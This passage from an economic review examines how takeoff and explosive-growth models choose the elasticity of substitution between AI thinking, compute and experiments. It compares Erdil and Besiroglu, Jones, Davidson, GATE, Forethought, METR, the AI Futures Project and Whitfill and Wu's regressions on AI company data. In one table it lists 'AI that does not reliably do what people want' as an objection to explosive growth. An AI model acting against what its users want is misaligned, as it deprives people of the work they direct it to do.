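Erdil and Besiroglu give this as a lower bound on the rise in output. If workers can't move into the tasks left to people, and those are 10% of all tasks, output rises 10-fold at σ = 0.5 instead of 100-fold. A 32-fold rise then requires σ = 0.6 instead of 0.33. Since 0.6 is well inside the published range for capital and labor of 0.45 to 0.87, those estimates would no longer make a serious bottleneck look unlikely. The actual rise is probably between the results of the two formulas, because an office worker can learn to wire a house but needs years of training.

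How many tasks people would keep is also uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu think it is realistic that 5% to 10% of tasks are ones people value only when other people do them. They consider 25% rather high, but less implausible if AI needs human supervision. They say they have no good information about the overall fraction of tasks that AI would leave to people.

### From nine objections to one probability

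Erdil and Besiroglu rely more on two arguments that assume AI can do all human work. One is the feedback between output and technology. If doubling all the inputs an economy can build multiplies output by 2^β, growth explodes when β plus the return to research exceeds one. With a return of 0.32, β only has to exceed 0.68, so growth can explode even if fixed inputs such as land limit output somewhat.

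The other argument does not need technical progress. If an AI system that does one person's work costs about $15,000, investing 20% of output would be enough for growth of 30% a year. At ten times that cost, even investing all output would barely be enough. This calculation uses a Cobb–Douglas function for capital and labor, but σ matters little in the long run because the economy can build more of both.

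A low σ between tasks threatens explosive growth mainly when automation stays incomplete. Erdil and Besiroglu consider their calculation for that case less robust than the other two arguments. They then estimate how likely each of nine objections is to prevent explosive growth.

| Chance of preventing explosive growth | Objections |
|---|---|
| 10–33% | Regulation; scarce inputs such as land and energy; slow automation; AI that does not reliably do what people want; economic statistics that miss the growth |
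| 1–10% | Research harder than expected; preference for human-made goods; no acceleration from earlier technologies; physical limits |

These ranges would imply a 43% to 91% chance that at least one objection succeeds if the objections were independent, but several depend on the same σ. Unreliable AI and a preference for human-made goods, for example, both leave some tasks to people, which doesn't slow growth much unless σ is low. Such objections tend to succeed or fail together, so the chance that at least one succeeds is lower than if they were independent.

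Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" (33% to 66% on their scale) if AI can do most or all economic tasks. They call probabilities below 20% "unreasonably low".

The 20% floor is harder to defend than the middle of the range. It partly relies on σ between tasks being no lower than σ between capital and labor, but no one has shown that the two are similar. If σ between tasks were as low as 0.2 or 0.3, several objections would become stronger, and the case for explosive growth would depend more on AI doing practically everything.

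Erdil and Besiroglu later helped build Epoch AI's GATE model. Its baseline σ is 0.61, near the middle of the range they cited in their review.

### Weak links and the timing of growth

Jones starts from the same formulas but emphasizes the delay. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, engines, antibiotics and the internet. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the managing editor of the journal that published the review, quotes Jones as observing that apparently none of these technologies changed the long-run growth rate. Many of them also automated parts of research.

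Jones explains this with weak links, as in Jones and Tonetti's model. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in the cold. Better engines or computers could not have made up for that failure.

Jones's economy-wide evidence is the share of value added that comes from information technology, which stayed between about 3% and 4.5% from 1985 to 2025 even though computing became vastly cheaper. If σ were well above one, the share should have risen steeply. A low σ alone cannot explain the share either, because at σ = 0.5 a millionfold fall in price would have cut it about a thousandfold. Either computers took over many new tasks, as in Jones and Tonetti's model, or σ is close to one.

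The value of σ differs between Jones's illustrations. In a talk on the review in May 2026, Jones said that unlimited software would raise output by about 2%, which is software's share of the economy. This corresponds to σ = 0.5, whereas Jones and Tonetti get 0.9% at σ = 0.3. Conversable Economist reports another calculation from the published review, in which AI replaces all cognitive labor, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by 19%. The CES function gives that result at σ = 0.2.

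For software, the choice of σ barely matters. For half of all inputs, σ = 0.5 would double output, while σ = 0.2 would raise it by only 19%. Whether workers change jobs matters even more. The 19% figure is based on everyone staying in their old jobs. With Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, in which displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, output would rise 2.4-fold even at the lower σ.

Erdil and Besiroglu, like Jones, expect most of the gains to come only once few weak links remain. They conclude that slow automation would probably only delay explosive growth, while Jones concludes that people should expect a long wait. The May talk gives the example of self-driving cars, which were still spreading more than 20 years after the American military's 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

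In his talks, Jones suggests that the changes will take about 30 years instead of five. He still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. The blog post's forecast of modest effects for "a decade or two" fits only the slower of the two scenarios in Jones and Tonetti's model. Jones presented only the slower scenario in February, but by May he had added the faster one, based on computers, with growth of up to 13% a year by 2040. Few people would call that growth modest, though it is still far below 30%.

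Jones does not assign a probability to either outcome. Jones calls the review's perspective "inherently speculative" and expects it to prove wrong in many respects (quoted in Kling 2026, *AI Links, 8/21/2026*).

### Which elasticity each review uses

| Review | How it specifies σ | Inputs | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2021 | A condition: high enough for capital to replace labor | Capital and labor | Explosive growth is plausible but far from certain |
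| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023 | A range of 0.45 to 0.87, compared with a threshold of about 0.33 | Tasks, with a range borrowed from capital and labor | About as likely as not, if AI can do most or all tasks |
| Jones, 2026 | Below one, with different values in different illustrations | Tasks | Growth could explode, "but slowly" |

Davidson's high σ and Jones's low σ are compatible, because full automation makes capital a perfect substitute for labor even if tasks remain complements.

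None of the three reviews estimates σ between thinking and experiments. Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold of one third would be misleading for research with a fixed supply of experiments. In their main formula, workers whose tasks AI takes over can move to the remaining tasks and add to the scarce input, but a laboratory cannot turn spare researchers into instruments or chips. Their lower bound fits this case better, and it has the same form as the limit on research effort, with γ in place of f.

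## How takeoff simulations set the elasticity

A takeoff simulation needs a specific value of σ to run. Most simulations use a value from studies of capital and labor, or set σ to one. None of the simulations described here uses a value based on measurements of thinking and experiments in research.

### Elasticities between tasks

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) estimates how long it will take to get from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. It weights each task by how much people earned from it in 2020. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, Davidson's best guess is that the stronger AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithm quality. In one of the report's illustrations, effective compute triples every year, so this increase would take about eight years. AI that already does part of the research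 can shorten this time, but σ between tasks limits by how much.

Davidson sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) at 0.67 and uses the same kind of task model for software research, chip research and the production of goods. At that value, if AI does half the tasks and people move to the other half, unlimited AI labor can raise output at most 8-fold. Davidson says a Cobb–Douglas function would give a faster takeoff.

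The elasticities for physical equipment differ between production and research. In production, unlimited thinking could raise world output only about fourfold while capital and technology stay fixed. A simple CES function with σ = 0.67 gives the same limit if equipment has a weight of one half. For research, Davidson chose values that make equipment much less of a bottleneck. He reasoned that billions of copies of the smartest people, running at 100 times human speed, would greatly speed up research but would increase the supply of goods and services far less with today's technology. This is a good reason to think the limit is higher in research, but it doesn't establish how high.

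The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh used a lower value, 0.5, between tasks in their 2024 model of growth with AI.

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the whole economy, sets ρ between labor tasks to −0.65 by default, which makes σ about 0.61. Users can choose any ρ from −5 to −0.2, which corresponds to σ from 0.17 to 0.83. If the labor available for a third of the tasks became infinite and the labor for the others stayed the same, the combined output of all labor tasks would rise 1.9-fold at the default, 1.1-fold at ρ = −5 and 7.6-fold at ρ = −0.2.

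The gap widens as more tasks are automated. Suppose AI does 90% of tasks in unlimited amounts, capital stays fixed, and displaced workers do not move to the remaining tasks. With *GATE*'s default σ and its default weight of 0.35 on capital, economic output would rise tenfold. With the same weight, it would rise by about a third at the bottom of the range for σ and about 1,800-fold at the top. *GATE* also lets users assume that displaced workers move freely, which would raise the default increase from tenfold to 45-fold.

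None of these numbers concerns experiments, because *GATE* makes progress in software and hardware depend on how much the economy spends on research, without treating researchers and laboratories as separate inputs. AI raises output, which lets people invest more in research, but it does not take over the research itself. The effect of this extra investment is weak. *GATE* derives an exponent of 0.14 on spending, so doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only 10%.

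### Values borrowed from capital and labor

These three models use similar elasticities, between 0.5 and 0.67. But as Tadepalli notes, all three draw on estimates of substitution between capital and labor, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

*GATE* shows how it calculated ρ. It converts both ends of the σ range that Erdil and Besiroglu also used, 0.45 to 0.87, to ρ and averages them. The average is −0.69, but *GATE* gives it as −0.65. This error has little effect, but the choice to average ρ rather than σ has a larger one. Averaging σ would have given a σ of 0.66. If people kept 10% of the tasks and displaced workers moved to them, the limit on the combined output of all labor tasks would then be about 870 times the original level instead of 350.

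There is some reason to borrow σ from estimates of how easily companies substitute machines for workers. Tadepalli shows that when compute is abundant enough that people do none of the automated tasks, σ between tasks equals σ between compute and human labor. If the set of automated tasks never changed, economists could therefore estimate σ between tasks from how companies combine machines and workers.

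In reality the set does change, because when machines become cheaper, companies also give them tasks that people used to do. This too replaces labor with capital. Long-run estimates like the ones *GATE* uses include both effects, so they probably overstate σ between tasks. That favors lower values, such as the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use.

*GATE* combines ordinary capital with labor in a Cobb–Douglas function, so σ for that pair is one. This is outside the borrowed range, even though economists estimated that range for capital and labor. The range might still apply to computers, which do the automated tasks in *GATE*, but the historical estimates mostly cover other machines.

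Epoch AI built *GATE* to study bottlenecks, and so chose to allow only values of σ below one. It also warns that extreme values can make the calculations unstable. Tadepalli's simulations use a range of 0 to 0.83, with the upper end taken from *GATE*, so they also exclude higher values without any evidence against them.

### Setting the elasticity to one

Setting σ to one assumes there is no fixed limit, so the simulation can show what would happen without one, but its results aren't evidence that no limit exists.

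*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, combines thinking and physical research inputs in a Cobb–Douglas function, with a weight of 0.7 on thinking taken from labor's share of research spending. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They say that research effort worldwide now grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's cognitive labor grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. These figures suggest that AI's cognitive labor grows roughly 25-fold a year.

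If thinking grows 25-fold a year, lowering σ from 1 (Cobb–Douglas) to 0.7 delays the moment when research first becomes ten times as fast by only about seven months. This assumes that experiments stay fixed, parallel work is never duplicated (λ = 1), and ideas have not yet become harder to find. Under Cobb–Douglas, thinking must grow 27-fold to make research ten times as fast. At σ = 0.7, the same growth makes research only 5.8 times as fast, and thinking must grow 197-fold for a tenfold speed-up.

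However, fitting a century of progress into a decade requires keeping up that pace for ten years while ideas get harder to find. Suppose research effort has had to grow by 4% a year to keep technology advancing steadily. After a century's worth of progress, the same percentage improvement takes about 55 times as much effort, so advancing at ten times the normal pace takes about 550 times the starting effort. Under Cobb–Douglas, this requires 8,000 times as much thinking. If thinking grew 25-fold a year, it would reach that level in less than three years.

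At σ = 0.7, research effort can never exceed 16.6 times its starting level. Even if thinking were unlimited from the first day, ten years would bring only about 51 years of progress, or about 35 if λ is 0.6, which would be extraordinary but well short of a century. Reaching a century with λ = 1 would require experiments to grow at least 33-fold by the end of the decade, or about 42% a year. The claim of a century of progress in a decade therefore depends on how fast the world can build laboratories and equipment, which is easy to overlook in a Cobb–Douglas calculation.

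MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect mathematics and computer science to accelerate more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. A single weight and a single σ for all research cannot represent this difference.

Many modelers choose σ = 1 partly because it simplifies the mathematics. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in a more detailed model it responds to. It combines labor and compute in a Cobb–Douglas function and treats research tasks as perfect complements. When AI does 99% of the tasks, people can concentrate on the last 1%, which raises research labor 100-fold and no further. In most of METR's simulations, research output still reaches 300 to 3,000 times its starting level by 2035.

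In METR's model, compute keeps growing along with thinking, so σ matters less and setting it to one is a fairly safe simplification. Setting σ to one is much riskier in a simulation that holds compute fixed while thinking grows a millionfold.

### Forethought's speed-up from full automation

Forethought's simulation of a software intelligence explosion holds compute fixed. It sets the elasticity σ to 1, which keeps the arithmetic simple enough for a few lines of code, and reports no runs with any other value. Forethought calls σ = 1 an important assumption and cites a separate argument by Davidson for values near one.

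The initial jump is to 30 copies of each researcher, all thinking 30 times as fast. Forethought's formula discounts the extra copies for duplicated work but not the extra speed, so effective thinking rises 30^0.6 × 30 ≈ 231-fold. With equal weights on thinking and compute, research speeds up by the square root of 231, or about 15-fold.

The table compares this speed-up with AI researchers' estimates and with Forethought's final range. The last column gives the σ at which 231 times as much thinking would produce the speed-up shown, assuming a CES function with equal weights.

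| Basis | Speed-up of software progress | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|
| Cobb–Douglas formula | 15 | 1 |
| Five AI researchers, asked about the total effect | 10 | 0.90 |
| The same five, asked about each source of speed-up | 28 | 1.2 |
| AI researchers, asked about working with less compute | 21 | 1.1 |
| Bottom of Forethought's range | 2 | 0.50 |
| Median of Forethought's range | 8 | 0.85 |
| Top of Forethought's range | 32 | 1.3 |

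The same five people gave answers that imply thinking and experiments are complements or substitutes, depending on how the interviewer phrased the question. Their estimates of the total effect on AI progress also ranged from 2 to 20 times. Surveys like this one can help rule out extreme values of σ, but they can't show whether σ is above or below one.

Forethought chose its median speed-up of 8 to be conservative and because it expected earlier AI systems to have already made many of the easy discoveries, not as a judgment about σ. But if scarce experiments are the reason the speed-up is 8 instead of 15, they should still be scarce after the first day, whereas the simulation returns to σ = 1 from then on.

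With Forethought's median values and an initial speed-up of 8, software doubles about 26 times in the first year at σ = 1. That equals 6.5 years of software progress at the recent pace, which Forethought would count as about 3.3 years of AI progress overall. If σ is 0.85 throughout and everything else stays the same, software doubles about 14 times, for about 1.8 years of overall progress. Forethought's main result is a probability of about 60% that more than three years of progress will fit into one year, and about 20% that more than ten years will. Both probabilities would be lower with σ = 0.85.

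Forethought also accounts for scarce experiments in its estimate of the returns to software research, which it measures as the number of times software doubles when cumulative thinking doubles. It lowers this estimate from about 4 to 3 because compute for experiments would no longer grow, and further adjustments bring it down to 1.2. Forethought applies the compute reduction only once, whereas with σ below one the returns would keep falling as thinking grew.

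Even with σ = 1, the acceleration in Forethought's simulation ends fairly early at the median values, after about seven doublings, because the simulation includes physical limits on software. Without those limits, a σ of 0.94 would end it at about the same point.

Forethought also mentions a thought experiment about an AI company with 30 times fewer researchers, each thinking 30 times more slowly. The argument is that if this company would make very slow progress, then far more thinking should make progress very fast. This holds at σ = 1 but not at σ = 0.5. Assuming equal weights and no duplicated work, at σ = 1 the imagined company would be 30 times slower than today's, and 900 times as much thinking would make today's company 30 times faster. At σ = 0.5, the imagined company would be about 450 times slower, but the extra thinking would only double the speed of today's company. A large slowdown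 in the imagined company is therefore not evidence of a high σ, and could even be a sign of a low one.

### Coding labor and research taste

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides thinking into coding and research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. It replaces the models behind the group's earlier forecast, AI 2027. It predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than those models did, largely because the group now expects smaller speed-ups from AI that does only part of the research.

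One CES function combines different coding tasks into a total supply of coding labor. Another combines coding labor with experimental compute to give the number of experiments a company can run. Research taste then determines how much the company learns from each experiment.

In this model, a σ below one limits the gains from coding but not from thinking as a whole. With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, unlimited coding labor could at most double the number of experiments. If research taste also became ten times better, the company would learn 20 times as much. The model's forecast date for superintelligence is therefore very sensitive to how quickly research taste improves as training compute grows. Jaffe and Sherburn's comparison of how well AI models and experts choose experiments is directly relevant to this part of the model.

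The AI Futures Project estimates how much faster research would be with unlimited coding labor and how much slower it would be with a tenth of the experimental compute, then calculates σ and the weight on compute from these two numbers. The group's 90% interval for research speed with unlimited coding labor is 2 to 201 times the present speed.

Forethought reports that researchers interviewed for AI 2027 expected the loss of compute to slow progress by 40%. If this figure is right and parallel work is not duplicated, the implied elasticity (σ) depends on the maximum speed-up from coding. A maximum of about 14-fold implies σ = 0.5, about 55-fold implies 0.67, and about 200-fold implies 0.74, all below one.

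Researchers can imagine working with a smaller computing budget more easily than they can imagine an elasticity, but their estimate of the slowdown from a tenfold cut is little guide to the effect of larger cuts. A Cobb–Douglas function and a CES function with σ = 0.5 can both match a 40% slowdown from a tenfold cut. After a hundredfold cut, Cobb–Douglas leaves 36% of the original speed and the CES function leaves only 12%. The forecast depends on these larger cuts because, when AI supplies hundreds of times as much thinking with the same chips, each unit of thinking has hundreds of times less compute.

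The 40% figure also conflicts with what AI companies spend. At σ = 1, it implies a weight of only 22% on compute, or 37% if λ is 0.6. At σ = 0.5 without duplicated work, it implies 7%. Research budgets imply a weight of two thirds. With that weight, losing 90% of the compute would slow research by 78% at σ = 1, and by more at a lower σ. Either researchers underestimate how much they depend on compute, or companies buy a lot of compute that adds little to the speed of research. A modeler who takes σ from interviews and γ from budgets would therefore combine inconsistent estimates of how much research depends on compute.

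The choice affects the timing of takeoff. The limit on the speed-up from coding and the slowdown from lost compute are two of the inputs that could extend the time from automated coding to superintelligence beyond six and a half years.

### Working backwards from the maximum speed-up

Davidson considers billions of fast-thinking copies, and the AI Futures Project considers unlimited coding labor. Both first judge the greatest speed-up that seems plausible, then choose a σ that produces it.

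Even a very uncertain estimate of the maximum gives a surprisingly narrow range for σ. With equal weights, a maximum between 2 and a million implies a σ between 0.5 and 0.95.

But that precision is of little use to a forecaster, because turning σ back into a maximum speed-up restores all the original uncertainty.

Two models can also have the same maximum research effort but approach it at different rates as thinking increases. With equal weights and σ = 0.8, the maximum is 16 times the starting level, the same as with a 25% weight on experiments and σ = 0.67. After a hundredfold rise in thinking, research effort would be 5.3 times its starting level in the first case and 9.5 times in the second. To choose between the two models, a modeler also needs evidence about smaller changes, such as how a company responds to having twice as many researchers or half as many chips.

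### The values compared

The table lists each elasticity with the inputs it applies to. Only four rows have inputs close to thinking and experiments: *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought, the AI Futures Project, and METR's labor and compute. Three of these four set σ to one.

| Model | Inputs that σ joins | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Takeoff speeds report* | Tasks, in production and in research | 0.67 | Capital–labor studies |
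| *Takeoff speeds report* | Thinking and equipment | Higher in research than in production | Judgment about the maximum speed-up |
| Korinek and Suh | Tasks in production | 0.5 | Capital–labor studies |
| *GATE* | Labor tasks in production | 0.61 (0.17 to 0.83) | Capital–labor studies |
| *GATE* | Capital and all labor tasks together | 1 | Standard form in growth models |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Thinking and physical research inputs | 1 | Assumed, with a weight of 0.7 from research spending |
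| Forethought | Thinking and experimental compute | 1 | A separate argument for values near one |
| AI Futures Project | Coding labor and experimental compute | Below one | Judgments about unlimited coding and reduced compute |
| METR | Research labor and compute | 1 | Simplicity |
| METR | Research tasks | 0 | Simplicity |

For research as a whole, Growiec and colleagues' estimate of 0.7 to 0.8 for the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research labor and research capital would be a better starting point than studies of factories. For AI companies, Whitfill and Wu have estimated σ between research compute and cognitive labor, using data on four leading developers.

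## The dispute over compute and researchers in AI development

*Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, 2025) argued that a fixed stock of chips would probably stop a software intelligence explosion. Epoch AI's researchers had earlier estimated that an explosion was about as likely as not if research needed only thinking. They now considered that assumption "most likely incorrect", because research also needs experimental data, which takes compute to produce.

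Epoch AI observed that, among the kinds of software it had studied, AI had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. It also observed that decades of automating programming and laboratory work had not dramatically accelerated science. Neither observation is strong evidence about σ between thinking and experiments. Compute and progress could rise together at any σ, and Epoch AI acknowledged that this pattern alone could not establish that thinking and experiments are complements. The modest gains from automated programming may only mean that writing code is a poor substitute for other kinds of thinking.

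### An estimate from factories

Epoch AI took its value of σ from American manufacturing, where Oberfield and Raval (2014), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, estimated the elasticity between capital and labor at about 0.7. Epoch AI wrote that at this value an explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. It did not show the calculation, but the growth condition derived earlier gives a similar answer. At σ = 0.7, growth stops accelerating once AI labor has grown 2.2-fold with Forethought's median values, or 7.2-fold with the lower weight on experiments from the earlier worked example.

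In the published *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, Oberfield and Raval (2021) estimate a σ of 0.5 to 0.7 for all manufacturing, with a slight decline since 1970, so the figure of 0.7 is now at the top of the range. They compare factories in places with high and low wages. Factories use more capital per worker where wages are higher, and the size of the difference implies a σ of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 within a single factory. The value for all manufacturing is higher because higher wages also shift sales toward factories that rely more on machines, which accounts for about a third of the substitution.

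An AI company resembles a single factory more than a whole industry, so an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3 to 0.5 is arguably the closer comparison. If thinking and experiments have equal weights, unlimited thinking could then speed up research by a factor of only 1.3 to 2, compared with about 5 at σ = 0.7.

However, these estimates hold fixed the technologies that factories can choose from. When Oberfield and Raval let those technologies change, σ lies between their original estimate and one. During a takeoff, AI would have a strong reason to invent research methods that need fewer chips, so a value closer to one seems more appropriate.

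Economists also disagree about how easily capital substitutes for labor. Oberfield and Raval cite other studies that estimate the elasticity of substitution (σ) at 1.25 and at 1.3 to 1.6. More importantly, none of these studies concerns research. Epoch AI said its evidence was of low quality and could not rule out a σ of one or more in AI research, but it still thought people should treat a software-only explosion as unlikely by default.

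### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson replied in an April 2025 Forethought note on compute bottlenecks. He had been told that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which corresponds to σ between 0.45 and 0.87. He argued that ρ in AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0 (σ between 0.83 and 1), and that compute would therefore hold back an explosion only in its late stages.

Most studies observe ratios of labor to capital that vary by only about a factor of two, but a software explosion would change the ratio by several orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to distrust any borrowed value, and it applies equally to values near zero. The true limit could be higher or lower than the CES function predicts.

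A reader commenting on Forethought's note estimated that compute for AI experiments had grown about 100 million-fold in 13 years, while research labor had grown 1,000- to 10,000-fold. By that estimate, compute per researcher rose at least 10,000-fold. At σ = 0.7, that rise should cut spending on compute, relative to spending on labor, to about a fiftieth of its former level. If compute takes two thirds of research budgets today, it would have taken about 99% in 2012. That is hard to believe, because researchers that year trained AlexNet, the network that set off the deep learning boom, on two graphics cards.

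Davidson found this persuasive against a low σ between labor and total compute. He noted that a defender of a low σ could still argue that better tools had made each researcher more productive, so effective labor had kept up with compute.

Estimates over longer periods tend to find a higher elasticity of substitution (σ). Davidson cites Charles Jones's suggestion that companies cannot use a sudden influx of workers well at first, but later develop methods that suit the new mix of inputs. Factories might need years to adapt in this way, while fast-thinking AIs might need only days or weeks. Oberfield and Raval's result for changing technology supports the idea that adaptation raises σ. The speed is less certain, because a company would also need compute to test new research methods.

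Davidson also mentions an extreme case in which AIs replace an experiment entirely by reasoning through the neural network's mathematics themselves. He says this is infeasible in practice. It would not help with a fixed stock of chips either, because the AIs also run on chips and would use far more computation than the experiment.

The economic studies count workers but don't account for the effect of making them smarter or faster at thinking. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median answer was six times.

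At σ = 0.7 with equal weights, even unlimited labor could speed up research only fivefold. If the survey is right, either σ is higher than 0.7 or better researchers do something that extra labor cannot, such as getting more from each experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn's results support the second explanation. Better researchers would then raise the limit on research speed without changing σ, so Davidson's conclusion that ρ should be higher does not follow from this argument alone.

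Davidson also argues that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. A skeptic could object that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. He adds that algorithmic progress had not slowed, even though the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments than ten years earlier.

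That history rules out perfect complements, since progress should then have slowed as the number of experiments fell, but it doesn't rule out σ of about 0.7 (ρ = −0.4). In the comments on Forethought's note, Davidson guesses that effective labor grew about tenfold in a decade, after allowing for duplicated work. If the number of near-frontier experiments halved over the same period, research effort would still have risen by about 46%, assuming ρ = −0.4 and equal weights.

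But a 46% rise is very little to sustain a decade of steady progress. If algorithms became three times more efficient every year, φ would have to be about 0.97, which means ideas would hardly have been getting harder to find. Under these assumptions, unlimited thinking could only about double the present pace of progress, but progress would stay close to that faster pace for a very long time, because algorithms would have to improve another 500 million-fold before the pace halved. A skeptic who thinks frontier experiments are essential can therefore still argue that progress has a low maximum speed, but has a much weaker case that it would soon slow down.

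Davidson relies heavily on his judgment of how fast AI software could improve with unlimited thinking but only today's chips. After talking to AI researchers, he finds a maximum below 10 times the present pace implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. With equal weights, a maximum of 30 times corresponds to a ρ of about −0.2, which sets the bottom of his range.

If compute has a weight of two thirds, a maximum of 30 would require a ρ of about −0.12 (σ of 0.89), so Davidson's judgment would support an even higher σ than he claims. But that judgment is itself open to dispute, because someone who expects experiments to be a severe bottleneck will also expect a low maximum. Davidson concedes that a skeptic could simply accept a low maximum.

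Davidson also argues that AI can improve by several routes, including small experiments, better software around existing models and better training data. If compute limits one route, a company can take another, so a bottleneck would stop an explosion only if it blocked every route. However, the easier routes could run out first.

### Davidson's probability and Epoch AI's answer

In his note, Davidson estimates a 10% to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He defines such an explosion as a 100,000-fold increase (about 17 doublings) in effective training compute in less than a year without more hardware. This definition allows growth to fade afterwards, so it does not require the elasticity of substitution (σ) to be one or more.

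Even within Davidson's preferred range, the value of σ can determine whether the result passes his threshold. In the earlier recalculation of Forethought's simulation, software doubled about 26 times in the first year at σ = 1, which passes the threshold, and about 14 times at σ = 0.85, which does not.

Ho and Whitfill's article, which Epoch AI published later in 2025, challenges the case for an explosion even at σ = 1. They estimate how fast inputs grew at OpenAI from late 2022. In logarithmic units per year, compute grew by 1.3, staff by 0.85 and software efficiency by 1.1. With a weight of two thirds on compute, the return to research is

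1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.95

If only thinking grows and σ is one, the relevant return is a third of this, or about 0.32. An explosion requires a return above one. Forethought's corresponding median is 1.2, so the two sides would still disagree even if they agreed on σ.

Ho and Whitfill's estimate of the return is probably too low, because OpenAI also benefits from research elsewhere. Academic labor and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's. Including them would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise the estimated return, but the estimate would have to triple to reach one.

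### What AI companies bought

Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to estimate σ from AI companies themselves. They collected yearly data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Each observation covers one company in one year, and the regressions use 27 of these firm-years. (The years that the paper lists for each company add up to only 25.)

Their method follows from the definition of σ. If a company minimizes the cost of its research, then

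ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The constant can differ between companies, so the estimate comes from changes within each company over time.

Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from the business database PitchBook and compute prices from cloud rental rates. Wages came from financial statements where available, and otherwise from job postings and salary websites. They estimated training compute from Epoch AI's database of published models and assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute.

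This regression gives σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make compute and labor strong substitutes. But it treats a unit of compute as equally useful in 2014 and 2024. If research requires tests close to the size of the newest model, the same chips support fewer useful tests as models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore also measured experiments by the number of frontier-sized training runs that the research compute could pay for:

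E = x · K / K_train

K_train is training compute, and x allows for learning from smaller runs. If runs a thousandth of the full size are just as informative, x is 1,000. Replacing K with E in the cost calculation gives

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) · ln(K_train) + constant

The estimate of σ is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

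To see how the same purchases can lead to such different answers, suppose the price of compute halves and training runs become ten times larger, while wages and headcount stay the same. Whitfill and Wu assume research compute keeps pace with training, so it also grows tenfold.

- Measured by total compute, the company bought ten times as much after the price halved. This implies σ = ln 10 / ln 2, or about 3.3.
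- Measured by frontier-sized experiments, the price rose fivefold, since each experiment needs ten times the compute at half the price. The company still bought the same number, which implies σ = 0.

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but models grew so fast that a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive. Companies also spent a rising share of their budgets on compute. That rise suggests that compute and researchers are substitutes if we measure the price of a unit of compute, which fell, and complements if we measure the price of a frontier-sized experiment, which rose.

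Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions with different data and methods. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Data or method | Firm-years | σ, total research compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimates | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
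| Local wages used to isolate changes in labor costs | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
| Different compute price | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

The period since 2020 is the most relevant to current AI research, but its total-compute estimate is less than one standard error above one. The standard errors are probably too small, because four companies are very few for this kind of calculation. Whitfill and Wu also simulated errors in their data, which raised the standard errors of the main estimates to 0.66 for total compute and 0.42 for frontier experiments. The 95% interval for total compute then runs from 1.3 to 3.9. The interval for frontier experiments extends up to 0.72, so it includes the 0.7 that Epoch AI borrowed.

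### The assumption about research compute

The most serious weakness is the assumption that the ratio of research compute to training compute (K/K_train) is always one third, which means the number of frontier experiments never changes in the data. Whitfill and Wu warn that if the ratio in fact changed a lot, this estimate "could be badly wrong".

Suppose the company in the example above really had σ = 1. It would keep spending the same amount on research compute, and at half the price it would get twice as much compute. But training runs would be ten times larger, so the company could afford only a fifth as many frontier-sized experiments. The price of each experiment would have risen fivefold and the number of experiments fallen fivefold, which correctly gives σ = 1.

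The one-third rule would not capture this. It would show a tenfold increase in research compute and no change in the number of experiments, giving σ = 3.3 for total compute and zero for frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu's estimates, 2.58 and −0.10, look similar. Companies with σ near one could therefore have produced both estimates if their training runs grew much faster than their research compute.

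The regression equation explains why the frontier estimate is drawn toward zero. With K equal to a third of K_train, the left-hand side becomes

ln(K_train) − ln(H) − ln(3)

Training compute now appears on both sides of the regression, so with it held fixed, relative prices can explain only differences in headcount. If headcount does not vary with relative prices at a given level of training compute, the estimate of σ is exactly zero, whatever its true value.

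This also weakens the main argument for preferring the frontier version. Whitfill and Wu reason that if total compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression should not change the estimate of σ. But research compute in their data is a third of training compute, so adding training compute was likely to change the estimate under either theory.

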